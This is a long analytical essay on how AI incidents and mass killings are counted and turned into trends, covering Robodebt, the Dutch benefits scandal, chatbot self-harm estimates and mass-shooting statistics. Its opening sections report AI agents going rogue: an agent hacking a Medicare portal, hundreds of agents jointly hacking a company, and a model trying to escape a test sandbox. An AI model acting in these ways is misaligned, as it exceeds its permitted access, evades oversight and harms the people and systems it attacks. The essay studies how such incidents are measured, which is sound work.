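The FBI's idea of a spree fits the agent's behaviour fairly well, since the agent failed at one target and moved on to another. But while police can trace one man from his house to his workplace, outsiders depend on OpenAI's logs to learn whether a single run of the model visited all the sites or separate runs did. Even with the logs, somebody would have to decide whether to count two copies of the same model as one perpetrator or two.

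### Nineteen cases and tens of thousands

OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Three weeks earlier, Axios had reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents (Mills, 2026, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*). The second figure is more than a thousand times the first, whereas the Congressional Research Service's counts of mass shootings differ by a factor of 107.

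OpenAI found, wrote up and decided to publish all 19 cases. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes six cases from September as the first under a new disclosure framework. The framework covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, according to *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* (Hürriyet Daily News). *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that all six took place within the previous six months and involved systems still in development. OpenAI added four more in October and rated two of them "critical", although it had taken months to discover them. A chart of these cases by publication date would mainly show how fast OpenAI investigates and publishes.

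In the Axios report, an incident is an episode in which a model took a step that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The incidents come from two companies instead of one, and from both internal testing and real use. They include both failed and successful attempts to get around safeguards, and some come from tests in which researchers were trying to make a model misbehave. Most have caused no known real-world harm. Mills relies on unnamed sources, who said the total could grow well beyond tens of thousands.

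The larger number is less surprising given how much the companies test. Mills's sources said that Anthropic and other companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a low rate of misbehaviour produces many incidents. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape a secure test environment in 1.5% of runs in adversarial experiments where the task was impossible without escaping. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts. The rate in ordinary use is presumably much lower, but a company could still double its number of incidents by testing twice as much.

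The AIID's rules would greatly reduce the Axios figure. Test episodes that neither caused harm nor came close to it would not count as incidents, and editors could file repeats of the same behaviour by the same model as variants. The tens of thousands of episodes might represent several hundred kinds of failure or only a few dozen. If there were only a few dozen, the 19 published cases would be a large share of them. It is impossible to tell without a breakdown by type.

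Grouping can hide just as much within a single incident. In the OpenAI incident that its chief executive, Sam Altman, considers the most severe, hundreds of agents worked together to hack an outside company. Altman and the press call it one incident, but a count of misbehaving agents would be in the hundreds.

### Why place works for killings and often fails for AI

When someone kills five members of a family in Modesto, the killer, the victims and the investigating police are normally all in California, and the state's count of mass killings rises by one. Dividing that count by the state's population makes sense because most of the people at risk are Californians. A killer who crosses a state line complicates the count, but this is rare enough that an analyst can handle each case individually.

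In the Medicare breach, the developer was in one country and the portal in another, and it is debatable whether anyone was harmed. Each rule for assigning an incident to a country is useful for a different purpose. A count by developer could help American regulators, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all American. But it would assign the United States many harms that happened elsewhere, and dividing those harms by the American population would not measure the risk to people in any country.

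A count by server suits a government that wants to protect its own systems. Bot Mutiny notes that Anthropic said at the Australian inquiry that a review of its transcripts had found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems, which is a count by server of zero. Counting by the people affected is best for measuring the risk to a country's residents, but many records don't identify those people.

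Regulators can still count AI incidents by city or state when the incidents have a physical location. A self-driving car hits a pedestrian on a particular street, and the Kansas lieutenant who tracked his estranged wife worked for a particular police department. Regulators can then compare the counts with miles driven or the number of officers. This doesn't work for a chatbot that gives the same dangerous advice in 40 countries on one afternoon, or for a model that deceives its developer during a test. For these, a named version of a model is a better unit than a country, because the developer can count that version's test runs or conversations and work out how often it misbehaves per million.

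## Who or what counts as a victim, and out of how many

In counts of mass killings, a victim is someone who was killed, and researchers usually divide the number of killings by the country's population. AI incidents have no standard definition of a victim. An analyst may count people, families, conversations or websites, and needs a different denominator to turn each count into a rate.

### Disputes about who died

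Databases of mass killings mostly agree on who counts as a victim. They exclude the killer, although coders sometimes forget to. The Gun Violence Archive differs by counting the wounded as well as the dead. Pregnancy can add one to a total. Officials put the toll of the 2017 church shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas, at 26 because one of the 25 people killed was pregnant. A toll can also rise years later if wounded people die. Las Vegas police raised the toll of the 2017 concert shooting from 58 to 60 after two survivors died of their wounds in 2019 and 2020.

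Neither change affects a yearly count of events, because both attacks were far above any threshold. But if a man shoots three people dead and one of them is pregnant, the attack is a mass killing under a four-death rule only if the coder counts the unborn child. A database that began counting unborn children would gain a few events, but the unit would still be a human life and the denominator would still be the population. Duwe's rate of about 1.5 public mass shootings a year per 100 million people therefore has the same meaning for the 1980s as for 2010.

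### Five possible victims of an AI incident

The AIID accepts harm to people, property or the environment, so it doesn't specify a single unit for counting victims. Sidhu and colleagues say the problem of how to count harm is unsolved when one model's failures affect many people or occur in many separate deployments. The table lists five possible units and a suitable denominator for each.

| Unit of harm | Example | Matching denominator |
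|---|---|---|
| A person | Police arrest someone after a false facial recognition match | People arrested on facial recognition leads |
| A family | Dutch officials wrongly accuse a family of benefit fraud | Families that claim the benefit |
| A conversation | A chatbot encourages a user to self-harm | Conversations about self-harm |
| A computer system | OpenAI's agent breaks into the Medicare portal | Systems that agents try to use |
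| Society, with no identifiable victim | YouTube recommends videos about election fraud to people who already doubt the result | Unclear |

The YouTube case comes from *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. The editors are unsure whether the recommendations directly harmed the people who received them, but they indexed the case because political polarisation may harm society as a whole. The number of victims could be zero, the number of viewers or the whole electorate. With intangible harms such as this, coders also often cannot tell whether harm definitely occurred or only might have.

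The number of victims can remain in dispute even when they are ordinary people who lost money and official inquiries have spent years on the case.

### How many people Robodebt harmed

Robodebt, an Australian government scheme that began in 2015, sent people demands to repay welfare benefits. It spread a person's yearly income from tax office records evenly across the year and compared the result with the income the person had reported while claiming. Someone who had worked for six months and claimed benefits for the other six could appear to have hidden income. The scheme ended in 2020, after the Federal Court found it unlawful.

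The AI Incident Database (AIID) records the whole scheme as one incident, *Incident 57*, dated 1 July 2015, with 39 reports. The record lists the harmed party as "Australian welfare recipients" and says "hundreds of thousands" received false or incorrect notices. More exact figures exist, but they are counts of different things.

| What the figure counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Records in the AIID | 1 |
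| People the government pursued for repayment | About 381,000 |
| People with an illegitimate debt | About 433,000 |
| Debts the government agreed to refund | 470,000 |
| "Victims", in a government statement | More than 500,000 |

*Accountability and justice*, a report that called for a royal commission into the scheme, estimates that the government raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against 433,000 people and pursued 381,000 of them for almost A$752 million of that. A count of victims would probably leave out the other 52,000 if it were based on financial loss, but would include them if it were based on false accusations.

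The government used two totals when the royal commission reported in 2023. The New Daily (2023) quotes the minister Bill Shorten referring to 433,000 victims, but the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives more than 500,000. The larger total may include people who received letters but were never recorded as owing anything. This total is at least 31% higher than the number of people pursued for money.

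A figure's unit can also change between a government document and a news story. In 2017 the government disclosed that it had cut 7,456 debts to zero and reduced another 12,524. One news story in the AIID's record describes these as about 20,000 debts and another as 20,000 people, although one person can have several debts.

Deaths would be even harder to count. One story in the record reports the testimony of a mother whose child, a victim of the scheme, had died by suicide. To count Robodebt as a fatal AI incident, a coder would have to decide that the debt caused the death and that the scheme used AI. CSET's coders thought it probably followed fixed rules without machine learning, and noted that it did not meet their definition of AI. The machine-assigned MIT labels on the same record list AI as the main cause. Depending on whether the scheme counts as AI, Robodebt can add half a million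 victims or none to a total.

### Parents and children in the Dutch benefits scandal

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority ordered parents it had wrongly accused of fraud to repay thousands of euros, sometimes over tiny mistakes. Its algorithm treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) puts the number of parents and caregivers accused in the tens of thousands, most of them from low-income families.

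The AI Incident Database's *Incident 101* covers the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, with six reports and an incident date of 1 September 2018. One report refers to 26,000 families wrongly accused since 2013, another to more than 20,000 parents, and a third describes a mother who received a repayment demand in 2012. The parliamentary inquiry covered accusations between 2004 and 2019, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). A chart by incident date would put all these cases in 2018.

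Two of the six reports are about a separate algorithm that the city of Rotterdam used to investigate people on welfare. About 30,000 people a year receive welfare there, and a person or language model estimating the number of victims from the record could easily include some of them by mistake. The AI Incident Database also lists the tax authority among the parties harmed, although the authority ran the system and made the accusations. The scandal presumably did the authority some damage, but few people would count it as a victim alongside the families.

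The scandal also harmed more people than the algorithm did, because officials accused some parents without using it. Counting the algorithm's victims separately requires knowing when officials began using it and which cases it selected.

Children are the largest group in dispute. The Dutch statistics agency found that the authorities took more than 1,100 children of affected parents into care between 2015 and 2020 (DutchNews.nl, *Over 1,100 children of childcare benefit victims taken into care*, 2021). The agency could not say how many of these removals resulted from the accusations. Registration began in 2015, so the total leaves out the scandal's first decade.

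A court has since recognised some children as victims in their own right. *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026), a parliamentary question to the Dutch government, concerns a ruling published on 25 November 2026. The children of one affected parent had sued, and the court in The Hague held the state liable for the harm they had suffered. Every family that claims childcare benefit has at least one child, so if an analyst who had counted one parent per family began to count the children too, the total would at least double, without any new accusation and years after the scheme ended.

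### How the unit fixes the denominator

How an analyst defines a victim largely determines what to divide by, but there can still be a choice. Dividing Robodebt's false debts by the number of people whose income the agency averaged measures how dangerous the method was, while dividing them by the number of people receiving welfare measures the risk to a person on benefits. The second rate would rise if the agency checked more people, even if it made no more mistakes per check.

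By one count in the AIID's record, a tribunal set aside 960 of the 2,699 debt decisions that people appealed, or 36%. This rate can't be applied to all debts, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal and many people never found out that they could.

Mengesha and colleagues propose a standard question format that requires analysts to state these choices before counting. The format is called SORT, for subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe: "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?" The subject is whoever or whatever is at risk, the opportunity is what exposes them to harm, and the risk event is the harm to count. A subject can be a person, a system, a conversation or a deployment, so analysts can ask several valid questions about the same kind of harm and get different answers.

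For Robodebt, a study might count how many of the welfare recipients whose income the agency averaged received a false debt each year. This would leave out the recipients' children and count a person with three false debts once.

A question can also be too narrow. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's assistance. A search for such cases would return few full matches and many partial ones, such as adults who died and teenagers who survived. They suggest loosening the question when partial matches greatly outnumber full ones. The looser question has to be used for both years, because otherwise the second year's count would include adults and survivors who were excluded from the first.

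### Evidence tiers and trajectories

Once the question is settled, the analyst estimates the harm and the exposure in two periods. Mengesha and colleagues sort the evidence for each estimate into four tiers.

| Tier | Method | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the number from an authoritative source | A regulator or company publishes complete data |
| 2 | Combine several partial sources | No single source is complete |
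| 3 | Ask experts for a plausible range | No public figures support even a rough estimate |
| 4 | Give no estimate | Experts cannot agree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100 |

The weaker of the two estimates determines confidence in the result, so excellent data on harm cannot make up for poor data on exposure. The fourth tier is the most useful part of the scheme because it lets an analyst report that the trend is unknown, even where a chart of incident counts would show a rise or fall.

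The analyst then works out how the danger of each exposure has changed:

change in harm per exposure = (harm in year 2 ÷ harm in year 1) ÷ (exposure in year 2 ÷ exposure in year 1)

A result below 1 means that each exposure has become less dangerous. Combining this with the direction of exposure gives four trajectories.

| | Harm per exposure falls | Harm per exposure rises |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rises | Mitigating | Escalating |
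| Exposure falls | Receding | Concentrating |

An escalating harm needs urgent action. A concentrating harm affects fewer people but more severely, so the researchers recommend measures aimed at that group. "Mitigating" is a slightly misleading name because total harm can still grow if exposure rises quickly enough. A harm is unclassifiable if either trend is smaller than about 5%.

### Chatbots and self-harm in the incident databases

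The method's main test concerns chatbots and self-harm. The subject is conversations between American users and chatbots, and the timeframe is a calendar year. An opportunity arises when the user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the risk event occurs when the chatbot encourages these or fails to discourage them. The method counts harms by conversation rather than by person, so someone who returns to a chatbot every night for a month could contribute 30 harms.

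Mengesha and colleagues first searched the incident databases, which should give a minimum, and then estimated the number of conversations from other data.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID records | 2 | 12 | 6 |
| Instances of harm in those records | 2 | 10,014–110,025 | At least 5,000 |
| Matching AIM records | 8 | 77 | 9.6 |
| Individual cases in AIM after cleaning | 1 | 3 | 3 |
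| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Estimated conversations about self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |

The measured growth in the same harm ranges from a factor of 1.7 to more than 5,000, depending on the unit. The AIID's 12 records from 2025 consist of the six individual cases, three safety tests in which researchers got chatbots to give harmful answers, and three composite reports. One composite report is a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. The other two, on OpenAI's user figures and on harmful chatbot characters, account for nearly all of the instances.

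The sum mixes people, test answers and chatbot characters, and it may also include people who were exposed to possible harm but not harmed. For example, OpenAI's figures describe users who showed signs of suicidal thoughts, most of whom may have received a reasonable reply. These users belong in the denominator, but a language model extracting the number of people harmed could have put them in the numerator.

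Even without the composite reports, the AIID would provide little evidence about the trend. The researchers' software is designed to give no trend if either year has fewer than three full matches, and 2024 had two. AIM's cleaned figures are just as small. Its three cases from 2025 include four harms, apparently because one was a murder-suicide. A database of mass killings would not count the killer as a victim, but there is good reason to include the killer in a count of people harmed by a chatbot.

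Composite reports distort other searches of the AIID too. Between 2022 and 2024, the number of records matching wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors stayed at six, but the instances of harm they described rose from six to between 15 and 71. The American Civil Liberties Union documented two such arrests in each of those years. One vague story about a large scam can add more victims to a year's count than all the carefully documented cases. For scams that used deepfakes to sell investments, matching records rose from 13 in 2024 to 21 in 2025, while the upper estimate of victims rose from 1,101 to 970,166.

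Composite reports are sometimes the only evidence of a widespread harm, so it makes more sense to keep them out of the yearly count than to drop them altogether. Analysts can still use them to estimate how common the harm is, as Mengesha and colleagues go on to do with OpenAI's figures.

### Estimating harmful conversations

No company or regulator publishes the number of conversations the question asks about, so the researchers combined several partial sources:

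1. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025 and 850 million in December 2025. The researchers filled in the months between with straight lines.
2. About 18% of ChatGPT's users were American, and ChatGPT had roughly 60% to 75% of web traffic to the main chatbots. Scaling up gives about 34 million weekly American users of all chatbots in January 2024, and 243 million in December 2025.
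3. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applied to every chatbot and every month, this gives about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
4. OpenAI also published the share of undesired answers that different models gave in difficult conversations about self-harm. The researchers put it at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gives 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

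Harm rose by a factor of about 1.67 and exposure by a factor of 3, so harm per exposure fell to about 0.56 of its earlier level (1.67 ÷ 3), which makes the trajectory mitigating. The paper prints this division upside down, as 3/1.7, but its result of 0.55 is close to correct.

The yearly totals hide a fall in harmful conversations during the second half of 2025. On the researchers' own assumptions, American users had about 31,000 such conversations a week in January 2024 (34 million × 0.15% × 60%). The number grew with the number of users until July 2025, then fell as OpenAI changed its models. By December 2025 it was about 29,000 a week (243 million × 0.15% × 8%), slightly fewer than at the start, although chatbots had seven times as many users. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method treats a rise followed by a fall within one period as a single steady change. A reader told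 that harm rose by two thirds could easily think it was still rising at the end of 2025.

### What the estimate assumes

Errors that stay the same from year to year do not distort this trend either. If the true share of users with suicidal thoughts were 0.3% instead of 0.15%, harm and exposure would both double, so the rate would not change. The method also counts conversations lasting over a week more than once, but this does not distort the trend if such conversations were equally common in both years.

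The share of undesired answers is a much greater weakness, because the whole fall in the rate comes from it. OpenAI measured it on conversations chosen to be challenging, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary ones, which would make the 2.4 million figure too high as well. OpenAI gave some of its results only as graphs or relative changes, and gave no figures for models before GPT-4o, which it released in May 2024. Models also tend to behave worse in long conversations, which several people who died had been having. If the newer models improved less in long conversations than in OpenAI's tests, the true fall in the rate was smaller.

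The other large assumption is that every chatbot behaves like ChatGPT. That became riskier as ChatGPT's share of users fell from about 80% to about 60%. As of May 2026, Google had not published comparable figures for Gemini, ChatGPT's nearest competitor. Character.AI is much smaller, with 28 million monthly users in 2024 and 45 million in 2025, but it is popular with teenagers, and its characters tend to agree with users. Most of the widely reported suicides involved teenagers. The rate among teenagers, or among users of chatbots that play characters, might well have risen while the overall rate fell.

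To express this uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues gave each estimate an uncertainty factor. They used a factor of 2 for harm, which means there is a 95% chance that the true number lies between half and double the estimate, and a factor of 1.5 for exposure. They then drew many random values from these ranges and classified each combination. This gave a weight of 58.6% to "Mitigating", 31.6% to "Unclassifiable" and 9.8% to "Escalating".

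With the same inputs, the rate per conversation falls by more than the 5% margin in about 82% of draws and rises by more than that in about 14%. The researchers then penalize disagreement between draws by subtracting 14 from 82, counting only the resulting 68% as classifiable, and dividing it between "Mitigating" and "Escalating" in the original proportions. The 58.6% for "Mitigating" is therefore not the probability that chatbots became safer per conversation. The penalty is cautious, and probably sensible because the uncertainty factors are themselves rough guesses. But a reader who takes 58.6% as little better than a coin toss will think the evidence is weaker than the researchers' own ranges imply.

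### Crashes, cyberattacks and deepfake scams

The method gives a firmer answer for self-driving cars because crash reports are compulsory. Reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the estimated distance driven rose from 57 million miles to 187 million, so the rate fell from 9.4 crashes per million miles to about 5.5. The method gives "mitigating" a weight of 91%.

The distance is the weak part of this calculation. For 2025, the researchers had to estimate the industry's mileage from that of one company, Waymo, and sources put its share at either 49% or 68%. They used the average. Using 68% would give a shorter total distance and a higher rate, about 7.5, which is still lower than in 2024. However, several companies sometimes report the same crash, and most of the crashes damaged property rather than injuring people.

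Intentional harms are much harder to classify because attackers do not publish their attempts. Mengesha and colleagues asked how many of the large financial firms that criminals had attacked with the help of AI suffered data breaches. Verizon, a telecoms company that collects breach reports from investigators and insurers, recorded 117 breaches at large financial firms in one year and 50 in the next. Breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Most of the sector's breaches were at firms whose size Verizon did not know, and the organisations that supply its data change from year to year, so the fall among large firms may not be real.

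Exposure to cyberattacks is even less certain. Almost every incident that large firms reported was a successful breach, probably because they dealt with failed attacks privately. The researchers estimated that there are 1,500 to 2,500 such firms worldwide, but could not estimate how often they were attacked. No source recorded which breaches involved AI, so the researchers assumed that nearly all sophisticated attacks did, and they gave no classification.

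Harm from deepfake investment scams probably increased, but by an unknown amount. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. Only about 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, and that was the first year the FBI's report had a section on AI. About 62,000 involved a type of cryptocurrency fraud that the FBI associates with AI-generated media. The number of complaints about deepfake scams in 2025 could therefore differ by a factor of 14, depending on which of these two groups is counted. Surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggest that fewer than 5% of fraud victims complain to a government body or consumer organisation, which would mean more than 20 victims for every complaint.

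The choice of denominator could determine whether the rate rises or falls. The number of American adults who use the internet, about 249 million, has hardly changed, so dividing complaints by it would show the risk per person rising by about half. This is the same kind of rate as mass killings per 100 million residents, and the right one for estimating how likely an American is to lose money. Dividing by the number of attempted scams would measure how often an attempt succeeds. Mengesha and colleagues suspect that this rate fell, because attempts seem to have multiplied faster than victims. Security companies report increases in deepfake fraud of 300% or 1,300%, but these figures cover different kinds of attack and different periods, and none of the companies counts attempts on American investors.

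## How a changed definition becomes a trend in mass killings

Even when exposure and danger stay the same, a recorded count can change by chance or because its compilers find or include a different share of events. Either change can look like a trend.

### Three false trends at a constant rate

In a hypothetical country with a stable population, 40 attacks a year kill at least four people each, and another 60 kill exactly three. Of the 40, ten happen in public and 30 within families. A complete database that requires at least four deaths will list 40 attacks a year.

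In the sixth year, the editors lower the threshold to three deaths. The count jumps from 40 to 100 and stays there. The jump is easy to see in a chart of yearly counts, but smoothing can hide it. A five-year rolling average goes from 40 to 52, 64, 76, 88 and then 100, which looks like a steady climb. The best-fitting straight line through the first ten years rises by about nine attacks a year.

Now suppose the written rule stays the same, with a threshold of four, but the researchers at first find only 60% of the attacks, and coders accept only 60% of those because the rest have too little detail. Each share then grows by 2% a year as archives go online and coders become more inclusive. After 20 years both shares are about 89%, and the count has risen from 14 to 32. The drift adds at most about one attack in any single year.

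Adding a class of killing changes the mix of incidents as well as the total. Suppose a database covers only the ten public attacks, which kill nine people each on average, and the editors then add the 30 family killings, which kill five each. The number of incidents quadruples, and the average number of deaths per incident falls from nine to six. A reader could wrongly conclude that attacks have multiplied, become less deadly and moved into people's homes.

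The extra class also makes later changes in public attacks look smaller. If public attacks then doubled from 10 to 20 a year while the extra class stayed at 30, the old database would show a rise of 100%, but the enlarged one would show a rise of only 25%, from 40 to 50.

### How much rare events vary by chance

Even with a fixed definition and a perfect search, the count changes from year to year. If mass killings happen independently and at a constant average rate, their yearly number follows a Poisson distribution. Its standard deviation, which measures how far a typical year is from the average, is the square root of the average. For an average of 30 mass killings a year, the standard deviation is about 5.5, and roughly 19 years in 20 will have between 20 and 41. Chance alone can therefore produce a fall from 35 one year to 25 the next.

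Adding years together helps, though less than one might expect. Suppose one five-year period has 150 killings and the next has 180. The difference is 30, and its standard error, the typical size of a difference due to chance alone, is about 18 (the square root of 150 + 180). Statisticians usually want a difference of about twice the standard error, so this 20% rise could easily be chance. If the true rate rose from 30 to 36 a year, it would take about seven years of data on each side to have a 50% chance of passing that test. For public shootings, which number about four a year, a 20% rise would take more than 50 years on each side.

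Noise therefore also hides false trends. If a drifting definition adds one attack a year, the effect can't be seen in a series that typically changes by five or six attacks from one year to the next.

Random events also come in clusters. At 30 killings a year, the average gap is 12 days, but about 15% of gaps are shorter than two days, which makes four or five such gaps in a typical year. People can easily mistake two killings so close together for the start of a wave. In Reason's *Making Sense of Mass-Shooting Statistics* (2013), James Alan Fox recalls 1991, when a man killed 23 people in a Texas cafeteria and a graduate student killed five at the University of Iowa. A rumour spread that someone would commit mass murder at a college in the Northeast on Halloween, but no one did. After a series of workplace shootings in 1993, talk shows ran specials about "ticking time bombs at the office",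 but workplace murders declined throughout the 1990s.

Fox attributes clusters to a mix of coincidence and copycats. Copying makes counts vary more than the Poisson formula predicts. If earlier killings inspired one in five mass killings, the standard deviation at an average of 30 a year would be about 6.8 instead of 5.5. The Poisson figures are therefore a minimum, and a difference that barely passes a test based on them deserves some suspicion.

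### Regression to the mean and the choice of start year

A very high or very low yearly count usually reflects chance as well as the underlying rate. The chance part doesn't carry over, so the next year's count will probably be closer to the average. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A chart that starts at a peak will therefore tend to show a fall, and one that starts at a low point will tend to show a rise.

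The trend in Grant Duwe's list of public mass shootings depends on which years are compared. The yearly number fell from 1999 to 2011, spiked in 2012 and then dropped back, according to *Mother Jones Claims the Rate of Mass Shootings Has Tripled Since 2011*, an article from Reason. A writer could have reported a 12-year decline in 2011 and a sharp rise a year later. The rate per person was flat over the whole period from 1982 to 2013, but the longer list that Duwe compiled with Fox and Michael Rocque starts in 1976, when public shootings were rarer, and shows a large rise.

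The 2012 spike is weaker evidence than it seemed at the time. Mother Jones counted seven public attacks that year. At Duwe's long-run average of 3.7 a year, chance alone would produce seven or more about once every 12 years.

A comparison between two periods can depend on where the later one begins. Fox (2024) notes in *Trends in U.S. Mass Shootings* that six of the nine modern American mass shootings with at least 20 deaths have occurred since Sandy Hook. Those six include Sandy Hook, which led many people to start counting. If the later period began the day after that attack, it would include five of the nine.

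The Marshall Project's *What You Need to Know About the Rise in U.S. Mass Shootings* (2022) compares five-year periods, which reduces the influence of unusual years such as 2017, when the Las Vegas attack happened, and 2020, when lockdowns probably helped keep the count to two. The latest five years had more public shootings with at least four deaths than any comparable period since 1966. The totals still depend on the year in which each period starts, but moving that start by a year changes them much less than it would change a comparison of single years.

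### The Harvard finding that mass shootings tripled

In October 2014, Mother Jones published *Rate of Mass Shootings Has Tripled Since 2011, Harvard Research Shows*, by Cohen, Azrael and Miller of Harvard and Northeastern. They used the magazine's list of public attacks with at least four deaths, which then had 69 entries. They concluded that the United States had entered a new period in 2011. On average, a mass shooting had occurred every 200 days between 1982 and 2011, and every 64 days since then.

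The researchers used statistical process control, a method engineers developed to detect changes in a factory. An analyst measures the time between events, calculates how much those gaps normally vary, and looks for a run of gaps too short to fit the old pattern. MinnPost (2014) quotes the researchers' argument that this is more sensitive than counting events per year when there are only a few. That is reasonable because a yearly count of two or three depends partly on whether an attack falls in December or January, while the gaps use the exact dates.

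Critics said the sample was too small to show anything but noise. Michael Siegel, quoted in the Reason article, pointed out that the 2007 Virginia Tech shooting had more victims than almost any entire year on the magazine's list. This is a good objection to a trend in victims, but the Harvard team measured the time between attacks, and Virginia Tech counts as one attack however many victims it had.

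Chance is also unlikely to explain the short gaps. Harvard School of Public Health's *Mass shootings becoming more frequent* reports 14 attacks in the later period. If attacks had still come at random about every 200 days, the probability of 14 within 896 days (14 × 64) would have been about 1 in 4,000. However, the researchers found the turning point by looking at the data, and a run of 14 could start at more than 50 places in a list of 69 attacks. The probability of finding such a run somewhere is therefore closer to 1 in 100, which is still low.

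The exact size of the increase is less certain. In WNYC Studios' *A Dreary Mythbuster*, Deborah Azrael gave the average gap between attacks before 2011 as 172 days, which would make the increase 2.7-fold. According to the Los Angeles Times' *You think mass shootings are happening all the time?* (2015), the 64-day average covers the period from an attack on a Nevada restaurant in 2011 to one on the Washington Navy Yard in 2013, so it leaves out any attack-free time after the second attack.

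### Shootings missing from the baseline

The main weakness of the Harvard result is that the magazine's list omits many early attacks that Duwe found. Comparing the two lists shows how these omissions affect the gaps between attacks.

| List | 1982–2009 | 2010–2013 | Increase in frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother Jones | 51 attacks, one every 201 days | 16 attacks, one every 91 days | 120% |
| Duwe | 96 attacks, one every 107 days | 18 attacks, one every 81 days | 31% |

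On the magazine's list, attacks in the early period come about every 200 days, just as the Harvard researchers found. On Duwe's fuller list, they come almost twice as often, and most of the later increase disappears. The rest could be chance, because at the earlier rate Duwe's list would have about 14 attacks in 2010–2013, give or take four, and it has 18. Duwe and the Harvard team were studying nearly the same kind of attack, so they disagree mostly because Duwe's list is more complete.

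The researchers answered doubts about the data by citing an FBI study, published a month earlier, of "active shooter" attacks between 2000 and 2013. Mother Jones' *Yes, Mass Shootings Are Occurring More Often* (2014) describes the 44 attacks in that study in which at least four people died as nearly identical to the magazine's own data for the period. A match would be reassuring, because the FBI had police sources that the magazine lacked. But in Duwe's comparison, the magazine's list had only 36 attacks in those years, eight fewer than the FBI's. The FBI study also doesn't cover the 1980s and 1990s, where the magazine's list has the largest gaps.

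The FBI counted an average of 6.4 active shooter attacks a year in 2000–2006 and 16.4 a year in 2007–2013. Its count includes attacks in which few people or nobody died. Those attacks are harder to find years later, so some of the rise may also come from better records.

Even so, the faster pace lasted. With a minimum of four deaths throughout, Mother Jones lists 59 attacks from 2013 to 2023, or one every 68 days, which is close to the Harvard team's figure. That rate is 56% higher than Duwe's baseline of one every 107 days. The country's population was about a fifth larger on average in the later period, so the rise per person was nearly 30%. With so few attacks, a rise of that size could still be chance. But the magazine probably also missed some recent attacks, which would make the true rise larger. The Harvard researchers were right that attacks had become more frequent, but "tripled"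 greatly exaggerated the increase.

### Fox's flat series and Duwe's two trends

Fox saw no trend in his series, which averages about 20 shootings a year, and described its changes as "largely random variability". He reached the opposite conclusion from the Harvard team mainly because he counted family and felony killings as well as public ones.

Azrael objected with an example from medicine. Cancer rates in the United States had been falling for about 30 years, but lung cancer among women had risen, and anyone who looked only at the total would have missed that increase. Fox replied, as Mother Jones reports, that it hardly matters to victims where they were killed or whether the killer was a stranger or a relative. That is a good reason to count family killings, but it doesn't justify combining them with public attacks when measuring a trend.

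Random variation could also hide a rise in public attacks within the total. If public attacks tripled from two a year to six while everything else stayed the same, Fox's five-year total would rise from 100 to 120. The standard error of that increase would be about 15, so the series would probably still look flat.

It may not have been entirely flat either. Pacific Standard's *The Simple Facts About Mass Shootings Aren’t Simple at All* cites a table in Fox's own work in which the FBI's figures drift upward from 1976–1994 to 1995–2004, and again to 2005–2011. But the population was growing, so the number of shootings could have risen while the rate stayed flat or fell.

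Duwe's study of 1976 to 2018 is the most useful of the three because it applies both definitions to the same list. It counts 845 mass shootings, or about 20 a year, in line with Fox's average. Of these, 158 were public, or nearly four a year. Duwe found that public shootings rose before 2018, long after the total had peaked. Both counts come from the same search, so differences in how databases collect cases cannot explain why the two trends diverge.

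Chance still limits what anyone can conclude from the public series. Four attacks a year come to only 40 in a decade, and 52 would be less than two standard deviations higher. Because these attacks are so rare, Duwe suggests that measures already known to reduce violence in general may be a better choice than measures aimed only at public shootings.

### Why 2019 has both 41 and 46 mass killings

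On 30 December 2019, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. mass killings hit new high in 2019; most were shootings* (2019) reported 41 mass killings that year in Northeastern's database, the most since 2006, the database's first year, when there were 38. Axios' *Mass killings in U.S. fall to nearly two-decade low* (2025) puts the 2019 total at 46, but Northeastern Global News' *Mass killings hit a 20-year low in US, Northeastern data shows* (2025), published the same month, still uses 41.

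The minimum of four deaths was the same throughout, so the researchers probably found five more cases after the first count. Nieman Lab reported that the team updates the database continually. According to Associated Press and USA Today's *Database of mass killings and shootings in the US*, its sources include FBI homicide reports and records from courts and local police, which may not be available until long after a killing. The first count in December could not have used most of this material.

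The five extra cases raised the total for 2019 by 12%. Revisions of that size can create a false decline, because older years have had time to gain cases and the latest year has not. The safest comparison is between first counts. By early December 2025 the database had 17 mass killings for the year, which is 59% below the first count for 2019 and 63% below the revised one. Northeastern Global News' figure of 59% is fairer, even though it uses an outdated total for 2019.

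### The fall in 2024 and 2025

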